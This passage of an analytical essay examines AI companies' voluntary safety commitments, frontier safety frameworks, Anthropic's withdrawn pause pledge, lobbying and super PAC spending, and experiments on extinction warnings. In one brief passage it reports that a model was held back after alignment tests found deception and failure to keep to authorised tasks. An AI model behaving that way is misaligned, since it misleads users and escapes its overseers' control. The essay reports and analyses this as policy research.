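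The audit used only material that the companies had published about themselves, and seven of the eight commitments didn't oblige them to publish anything. A zero could therefore mean that a company had done nothing or that it hadn't disclosed what it had done. Companies have a decent reason not to disclose details of their weight security, since those details could help someone steal the weights, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each described some of their precautions. Some commitments also made little sense for some signatories. For example, a company that mostly builds on other firms' models has few weights to protect.

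In other places the scoring was generous. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they all belonged to the same government consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority, which is surprising in Google's case given what happened to its ethical AI team.

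So the 53% is roughly the share of promises for which companies had published some evidence, not the share they kept. The audit also can't show how much of this they would have done without the promises. For example, every company described what its models can do, which any company selling a model would do.

### How a safety framework works

Safety frameworks are longer than the White House commitments and set out a procedure rather than general promises. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many more companies promised to publish a framework.

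Frameworks consist mostly of if-then rules. The company first chooses which dangers to watch for. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists the usual ones as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. For each danger, the company describes an ability that would make a model much more harmful, such as giving a person with basic training serious help in making a pathogen. It then tests whether new models have reached that threshold, often using a version that doesn't refuse requests, because refusals could hide what the model can do. If a model has reached it, the company must add safeguards that it chose beforehand, such as tighter security around the weights or filters that block certain questions. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company should stop training or hold the model back. This last rule is the most likely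 to make a company lose its lead over competitors.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research nonprofit, compared twelve companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard is high, and nuclear engineers have had decades to develop theirs. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies already do. A company that adopted the best provision among the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

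Much of the weakness is in the wording. Many companies write that they "may consider" drastic steps such as a pause, or will act "as appropriate". Several judge their own risks relative to what competitors are doing, and all twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and seven had no provision for internal audits. The companies did better at explaining how they decide whether to release a model, with ten scoring at least 50%.

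Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a careless company with a long policy could outscore a careful one with a short policy. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Still, vague wording is a fault in a document meant to bind a company, however well that company behaves in private.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company "to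 temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment, which hadn't depended on what anyone else did. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports the company's explanation that the industry hadn't reached the consensus about risks that Anthropic had hoped for. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

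The new version contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provision for outside review, and an appendix of commitments about competitors. Anthropic (2026) presented these as ways to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and they may do that. Outside reviewers who read a full risk report will know more than Wang and colleagues could learn from company websites. But if reviewers find that a model is dangerous, they can't require Anthropic to stop, as the old rule would have.

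Anthropic's reasoning is coherent and resembles the argument about racing careless rivals that Seymour described in Jacobin. But the argument was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause even though it already had competitors. A promise to pause regardless of what others do matters only if others keep going. The company seems to have bet that others would follow its example, and it dropped the promise when they didn't.

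Whether this counts as breaking a promise is debatable. Anthropic withdrew the commitment before any outsider could see whether the company would honour it, and it had always said it would update the policy regularly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

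### The grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas and evidence up to 3 June. No company received an overall grade above C+.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
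|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The reviewers' comments are more informative than the grades. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous abilities. OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely inside the company before outsiders finished testing it. It was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release against executives' wishes. Meta has a reasonable whistleblower policy but has enforced an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising the company.

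Some comments could have come from the AI-ethics side. One reviewer thought the companies' idea of a dangerous ability was so narrow that it was "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Another complaint, which the report calls a "safety-washing" critique, was that companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when they differ only marginally on the largest risks. The institute had also added indicators for serious incidents and military use.

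The institute is hardly neutral. It organised the 2023 pause letter, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises models whose weights anyone can download. It added that it is also risky to let "a handful of companies" decide behind closed doors what is safe.

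These are good reasons to be wary of small differences between grades, especially as the reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, but they don't explain the overall result. A reader who thinks extinction is a fantasy can ignore the last column of the table and still find no grade above B- in the two columns beside it. The institute also had to assume that official company reports were true, so any false statements would probably have raised the grades.

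### What safety tests measure

Part of the grade for current harms comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. In the 2024 study *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues examined whether such tests measure safety at all. They combined the results of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one score for general ability, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. If the two rise together, a company can improve a model's general ability and claim to have made it safer.

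Many benchmarks had this problem. More capable models also did better on popular tests of moral judgement and truthfulness, perhaps because recognising a false statement takes knowledge. Scores on tests of social bias had little relation to general ability. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models did worse, because they had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

The models tested in the study are now long out of date, but the study influenced how researchers design tests. In 2025 some of the same researchers published MASK, a benchmark that distinguishes dishonesty from ignorance. It first establishes what a model treats as true, then pressures the model to contradict it. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The Safety Index now draws on benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, including tests of honesty under pressure, but one reviewer thought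 that passing the Index's benchmarks showed only "basic functionality".

### Protective technology as a way around the law

A safety measure can work as advertised and still help a company escape oversight. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) develop this argument from the work of Tim Wu, a law professor who wrote in 2003 about software that makes the law less burdensome to obey. A company can use technology to put its conduct outside existing rules, or to influence the rules that lawmakers write next.

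Their example of the first is a deal that Google and Mastercard made in 2018. Google knew who had seen an advertisement online, and Mastercard knew what people had bought in shops. A technique called private set intersection let them find matches in their encrypted records without either company seeing the other's customers. Google could truthfully say that this protected personal information. But privacy laws generally apply to data that identifies people, so encryption also gave the companies an argument that the laws didn't cover what they were doing. Google still learned which advertisements led to purchases, and could use this to influence shoppers more effectively.

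Yew and Judge think that tests of dangerous abilities do the second job. In 2024 Amodei argued against parts of a Californian bill because the science of testing models was still young, which he called "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the American government a year earlier. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on such tests in their own frameworks, and OpenAI describes its tests as "science-backed". On this account, the companies treat the tests as good enough to earn the public's trust but not good enough to go into law. Yew and Judge also quote Anthropic's assurance to customers in 2023 that its new policy would "not alter current uses of Claude", its AI model.

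They show only what safety work can be used for, which is less than many critics want to prove. They don't claim that these technologies fail to protect anyone, or that companies developed them to avoid regulation. Amodei was also largely right about the tests. Stelling and colleagues found that measuring and evaluating risk was the industry's weakest area, and that even a company copying everyone's best provisions would score only 39% there. But immature tests are a bigger problem for self-governance than for law, because a company's framework depends on its tests to trigger the safeguards, while a government can also use inspections, penalties and liability for damage.

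Since then, the voluntary documents have become a basis for regulation. California now requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for violating their own. This is evidence against the idea that frameworks only serve to prevent regulation, though it does give companies a reason to write rules too vague to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains unclear.

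### Two delays and a public rebuke

Two decisions in the autumn of 2026 are evidence that self-governance is not all show, because companies gave up something valuable for it. In one of them, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had problems with deception and with keeping to authorised tasks.

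OpenAI had run those tests internally, so it could probably have released the model without the public learning how badly it did on them. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so holding it back made commercial sense. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do if a dangerous model were also an excellent product.

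Anthropic's decision to pause alone, nine months after it dropped its promise to do so, is harder to explain as quality control. On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

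Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, then used a model to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors haven't stopped, which helps explain why a six-week delay at one company would have so little effect worldwide. Critics can use the estimate to call the delay a gesture, but it also supports Anthropic's statement in February that one company achieves little by stopping on its own. The delay was voluntary, and Anthropic could have ended it at any time.

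The announcement came twelve days after people whom progressives might have expected to defend the company publicly attacked it. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the withdrawn promise to pause. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including that of Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. The institute had ranked Anthropic first in July, but with a grade of only C+.

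The signatories included safety researchers, the psychologist Steven Pinker, a longtime sceptic of AI doom, and some accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They can't all have signed for the same reason. But the organisers plainly believe that AI could kill everyone, which gives them more reason than sceptics to fear companies breaking their safety promises.

### Promises kept, broken and withdrawn

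Companies have mostly kept the promises that took little effort or helped sell their products. Fifteen of the 16 companies in the White House audit described their models' abilities and listed uses they consider inappropriate. Most of those whose models generate pictures or sound have adopted some form of labelling. Twelve companies published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

Six others that signed in Seoul, including Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had published nothing when Stelling and colleagues did their review. The Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai in 2026. xAI had committed to sharing the results of its safety tests, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4's hacking abilities also exceeded thresholds in the draft of xAI's framework. The final version,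 published in August, did not include those thresholds.

Companies withdrew their most important promises, usually by revising their policies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI retreated from their pledges to pause, and between 2024 and 2026 the same four gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their technology. A company that reserves the right to revise its policy hasn't lied when it does so, but it may already have gained employees, customers and politicians' goodwill from the earlier version. These reversals are the best evidence for the charge that self-governance is mostly show, because the promises were among the few that could have required large sacrifices from the companies.

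Many of the remaining promises are too vague to test. Nobody can say when a company has done enough to satisfy a commitment to "advancing privacy", and a company that says it may consider a pause can keep that promise without ever pausing. The commitment to secure model weights is fairly clear, but outsiders can't see whether companies meet it, though an auditor with access could check. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

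## Lobbying records, campaign money and executives' public statements

If AI companies use extinction warnings to shape regulation, political records should show their executives and lobbyists telling lawmakers that AI could wipe out humanity. The records should also show the companies asking for rules that would cost their rivals more than them, and resisting rules on products they already sell.

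Resistance to rules is weak evidence for the argument, because companies that never mention extinction also resist them. The argument's distinctive claim is that companies choose to frighten the people who can regulate them, and that they want some of the rules that follow.

### What executives have said about extinction

In December 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter compiled what leaders of the largest technology companies had said about extinction from AI. Most had dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. If extinction warnings help the industry, these companies should be giving them, since they make the most money from AI.

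| Company | What its leaders said |
|---|---|
| Meta | In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. In 2024 he said nothing planned for the next year came close to an existential risk |
| Microsoft | In 2023 Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, but the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed that year's extinction statement |
| Amazon | In 2018 Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" |
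| Nvidia | In 2023 Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven |
| Apple | In 2023 Tim Cook called for regulation but didn't answer a question about extinction |
| Google | In 2023 Sundar Pichai gave humanity losing control of the technology as a possible downside |
| OpenAI | In 2015 Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei has warned of extinction, but wrote a long essay in 2024 about how well things could go |

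Elon Musk was the only head of a very large technology company who had said outright that AI was an existential risk. Among the other companies, Nvidia fits the capture argument least well. Its value grew from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was telling people there was nothing to worry about.

According to one story in the compilation, from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want policymakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by rushing into AI. He evidently expected talk of extinction to bring regulation he would dislike. His guess doesn't prove what effect the warnings have, but he had a strong financial reason to guess correctly.

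Critics can answer that Meta and Amazon already had enormous profits, whereas OpenAI began with little except a story about the future. Altman's record gives this reply some support. In June 2015, while co-founding OpenAI, he said that "AI will probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", and added that there would be great companies in the meantime. By November 2023 he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and the only downside he named in a September 2024 essay was disruption to jobs. A commenter on the compilation wrote that Altman seemed to have used the risk to win support for OpenAI, then stopped raising it once safety became less profitable than growth. The compilation's author largely agreed that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015.

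Altman joined the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, when OpenAI was large, rich and considering a stock-market listing. Gebru would connect the warning to the listing. But OpenAI raised far more money in 2024 and 2025, when Altman was mostly reassuring, than in the years of his bluntest warnings, so it didn't need the warnings to attract investors.

The prediction about extinction warnings therefore doesn't hold for the industry as a whole. It fits Anthropic fairly consistently, OpenAI up to the middle of 2023 and again in 2026, and Google mainly in Demis Hassabis's statements. This comparison rests entirely on public statements, though, and a company can say something different to officials in private.

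### OpenAI's requests to the European Union

In 2022 the European Union's draft AI Act put the heaviest duties, such as traceability and human oversight, on systems it classed as "high risk". Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom-of-information requests to obtain records of OpenAI's dealings with European officials. At a meeting in June 2022, three OpenAI employees told the European Commission they were concerned that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. That September, two months before ChatGPT came out, the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. It wrote that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was by itself "not a high-risk system".

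The European Parliament approved its version of the Act on 14 June 2023. It matched several of OpenAI's requests.

| What OpenAI wanted in 2022 | The draft by June 2023 |
|---|---|
| General-purpose systems should not count as high-risk by default | No longer suggested that they were inherently high-risk, and gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties |
| Legislators should scrap an amendment making a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work | Did not contain the amendment |
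| Minor uses in schools and hiring, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions, should escape the high-risk label | Exempted systems that only assist human decisions |

The shorter list still required companies to prevent illegal content, disclose copyrighted training material and assess risks. Parliament's version was also a negotiating position for upcoming talks with the member states.

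"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo. OpenAI did get its main requests, but that doesn't prove that its white paper caused the changes. Google and Microsoft had already lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had commented at policymakers' request. Some of OpenAI's points were also sensible. It wanted to update systems quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials to reassess them, and few people would consider a machine-drafted job description dangerous.

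The white paper is damaging mainly because of how OpenAI defended itself. The company listed its safety measures, called them "industry-leading" and suggested that they should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now read this as "trust us to self-regulate". He said the company refused when legislators proposed making the measures it boasted about a legal minimum.

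In these records, OpenAI told officials that its products were fairly safe, as a toy or car manufacturer might, and nothing shows it frightening them. The white paper supports the prediction that companies resist rules on what they already sell, but it is evidence against the idea that they win lenient treatment by stressing the danger.

The capture argument fits OpenAI better in 2023. In May, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, noticed the "very, very delicate phrasing" of such requests. OpenAI wanted rules for AGI, or for models above a certain threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. She thought technology companies saw regulation as probably inevitable and supported some of it to head off bolder reform.

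Together, the Brussels records and West's observation make the strongest case for regulatory capture in OpenAI's history, because the company had resisted strict rules for its existing products and then asked for strict rules on something else. But if models keep growing, a threshold that exempts a company's product this year will cover its product next year. Frontier laws in New York and California now cover models that companies sell to the public.

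OpenAI didn't keep asking for such rules either. By May 2025 Altman was telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", according to *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026). A company using fear of future AI to protect its present business should have kept asking for licences. OpenAI stopped once a licensing system seemed more likely to slow it down than to help it, or perhaps once Washington lost interest.

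### Rules that would burden rivals

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. They asked what the industry wanted from policymakers and how it tried to get it. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

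Experts brought up agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, in 15 interviews. They named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. They mentioned influence over academics, usually through funding, in ten interviews, and information management, such as a company withholding details of its training data, in nine. The status that officials grant to technology executives and influence over the media each came up in seven.

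Most of the experts feared weak rules or none, rather than heavy rules that only big firms could afford. Companies using policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews. One expert thought legal barriers hardly mattered because a single training run could cost a billion dollars, which already keeps small firms out. A former congressional staffer described a subtler approach, in which a large company gets the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up.

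The experts' examples of agenda-setting also differ from what critics of extinction talk would expect. Companies told policymakers that America had to win a race with China and that safety rules would hold back innovation. An AI-ethics researcher complained that the attention given to generated text and images let police and military uses go unnoticed. Another expert thought that voluntary commitments and policies like Anthropic's were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. This last example supports the progressive suspicion of self-governance more than the suspicion of extinction warnings.

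The study's seventeen interviews can't measure how often anything happens, and they took place before the largest campaign spending began. Most of the experts didn't think American AI policy was already captured. Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it produces a policy that works against the public interest, and there was little American AI policy to judge.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, though they have often used existing rules to their advantage. The paper opposes a central AI regulator, so a long record of such lobbying would have helped its case.

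Larger collections of documents show the same pattern. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues read 100 news articles on AI regulation. They gathered 25 themselves and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the AI Act. They found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, such as lobbying, officials taking industry jobs, and companies disregarding existing law. The three most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), complaints about red tape (15), and appeals to the national interest. None of these depends on AI being dangerous.

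Birhane and colleagues are harsh critics of the industry who want the public to treat capture as an emergency, so they had no reason to overlook a cynical use of extinction warnings. But their counts are rough. Two people coded each article, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. Their definition of capture is also very broad and includes breaking copyright law.

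Consultation responses are a more direct record of what organisations tell regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It tested whether businesses overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. Allowing for length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and law. Information overload came up as a problem in only one of the 2024 interviews, so the two studies agree.

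Tran and colleagues counted citations, though, so their result rules out only one supposed route to regulatory capture. They didn't examine private meetings, dinners or phone calls, where a company can influence policy without being cited. Earlier research that they review found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules.

Some accusations of capture come from the industry itself. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a LessWrong post, describes the tactic in its title as alleging capture in order to defeat regulation. Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of some corporate accusations, citing, among other examples, statements by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's founders have since helped fund the largest campaign against state AI laws. Progressives who call frontier laws a gift to big companies are therefore repeating an argument that big investors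 also use. The argument may still be right, but investors' use of it is a reason to check who gains from it.

### Campaign money in 2025 and 2026

That campaign began in August 2025, when a network of super PACs called Leading the Future started with about $100 million. Super PACs are American campaign committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. In July, Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) described the network's purpose as blocking state rules on AI and punishing the lawmakers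 who push them.

A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support stronger safeguards, with substantial backing from Anthropic. The two networks clashed most over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gave an earlier combined total of $21.3 million, over two-fifths of everything the networks spent in the primaries.

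Bores, the author of a law that Leading the Future disliked, lost in June, which was the result the network had paid for. It had spent less than the other side. But his defeat did not weaken support for similar laws. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores said afterwards that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

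The industry's groups mostly avoided close races in the general election. Of the direct spending that Sledge traced, 5% went to contested races, and campaign-finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. The most that Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

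In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counted $250 million from cryptocurrency and AI groups combined, of which the AI groups accounted for about $79 million across 68 seats. White found that most of the money in competitive races had backed losers, and showed how a crypto group could advertise a success rate of about 92% by giving modest sums to candidates who were certain to win. Leading the Future also favoured safe seats, so its number of victories would be weak evidence of its power over voters, though it may still have earned the winners' gratitude.

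Progressives had reason to be pleased with the result. In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* argued that technology companies and their executives had spent hundreds of millions of dollars and largely lost. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding those companies to account. The group had found only two such advertisements from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. But Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost as Democrats won control of Congress, so some of Leading the Future's losses probably had more to do with party than with AI.

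The capture argument depends more on what the donors wanted than on whether they won. In 2025 and 2026 the biggest political spenders in AI wanted fewer and weaker rules, and they attacked a frontier law that big companies should have welcomed on the usual account of capture. Leading the Future has also made its money harder to trace. Bot Mutiny relays Sledge's finding that the group routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. All this is good evidence for progressives who distrust the companies' promises, but it doesn't help them show that extinction warnings are a lobbying tool.

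### The money behind extinction warnings

Critics have a stronger case against the organisations that do warn lawmakers about the risk of extinction, because these have rich donors too. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper. The Musk Foundation's gift to the institute that year was tiny in comparison.

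In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was the main backer of an institute that paid for AI staff in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the staff would put extinction at the top of Washington's agenda and favour licences that suited the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. An academic told Wei and colleagues that some government posts have no budget or need outside money, which gives any donor with a cause a chance to fund staff. Wei's study is not entirely independent of Open Philanthropy, because he was a fellow at RAND, a research organisation that has received money from the foundation.

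The study counts paying for staff or advocacy as capture only if the industry's influence leads to policies that harm the public. That depends partly on what the donors fund. The Future of Life Institute wants to ban superintelligence, at least for now, which would block the main plan of the companies accused of benefiting. A foundation that paid for work on licensing could have helped OpenAI in 2023, whatever its reasons. In both cases a few wealthy people gained influence over policy that ordinary voters lack, and progressives can object to that even if the policy is good.

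Anthropic is the hardest case, because it warns of the danger, sells the technology and funds political groups. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Accounts of the company's own donations differ. Gioino writes that Public First Action, an affiliated group, received $20 million from Anthropic and spent money supporting Bores. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network on condition that none of it went to elections. Even with that condition, a donation that covers a group's other costs can free up money for campaigning.

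Anthropic's conduct matches the capture argument better than any other company's. It has warned of catastrophe and favoured regulation in general, although Amodei opposed parts of California's bill in 2024, and in 2026 it gave money to a group linked to Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, so a law that requires one creates little extra work for it and may create more for a less prepared competitor, much as the former congressional staffer described. But the same laws bind Anthropic and expose it to fines. They mostly don't apply to small firms, and the rivals they would burden are companies such as Meta and xAI, whose safety practices reviewers have graded far lower. A company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would also support these laws, so Anthropic's position on rules that would hurt it more than its competitors, such as an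 enforceable limit on training for whichever company is ahead, would be better evidence of its motives.

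## Experiments and surveys on what people worry about and whom they trust

Extinction warnings reach the public as well as officials, and two of the critics' arguments depend partly on how the public reacts. One is that the warnings distract from other problems, so people who hear them should worry less about discrimination or lost jobs. The other is that they work as advertising, so people should be more impressed by AI, or by the companies that build it, after hearing them. Researchers can test both arguments by showing warnings to some people and not to others.

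### Extinction headlines and other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, report the largest test of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

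Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with the opening lines of a story, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's current harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

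Everyone then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI "will cause or be capable of causing the described issue", a question they later thought mixed several judgements. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

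The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. On a ten-point version of the June question, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but the evidence for that increase was weaker. Under the distraction argument, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
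|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | February | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. With many tests, a few p-values will fall below that by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi, who had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, adjusted theirs upward.

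The only clearly statistically significant change was an increase in February, when people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing present harms. In May, ratings of impact fell, as the critics would expect, but the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The June study was larger and found no such fall, and its results make a true fall of more than about a fifth of a point unlikely. The May and June studies differed in ways that might matter. The May study included Britons, and its participants each rated one statement of each type, whereas participants in June rated all of them.

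In the June study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes summed this up on social media by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". A LessWrong post, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, called the phrase obnoxious but pointed out that any bias it revealed would have pushed Hoes towards the opposite finding.

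The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which each person has a fixed supply of worry, but they are much weaker evidence about the other versions. Participants answered right after reading five headlines, and years of headlines might have an effect that five don't. Participants could also give every danger the highest rating, while editors and legislative committees have to choose among dangers. The control group read nothing, whereas in a real newspaper a story about extinction takes the place of another story.

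*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, interprets the result similarly. It treats the finding as evidence against the idea that talk of distant dangers distracts individuals from present ones, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which counts of documents and budgets can address more directly. Hoes also makes a modest claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that talking about distant dangers need not make people less alert to the ones they already face. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since the warnings of 2026, which were louder and accompanied by real incidents.

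### Warnings as advertisements

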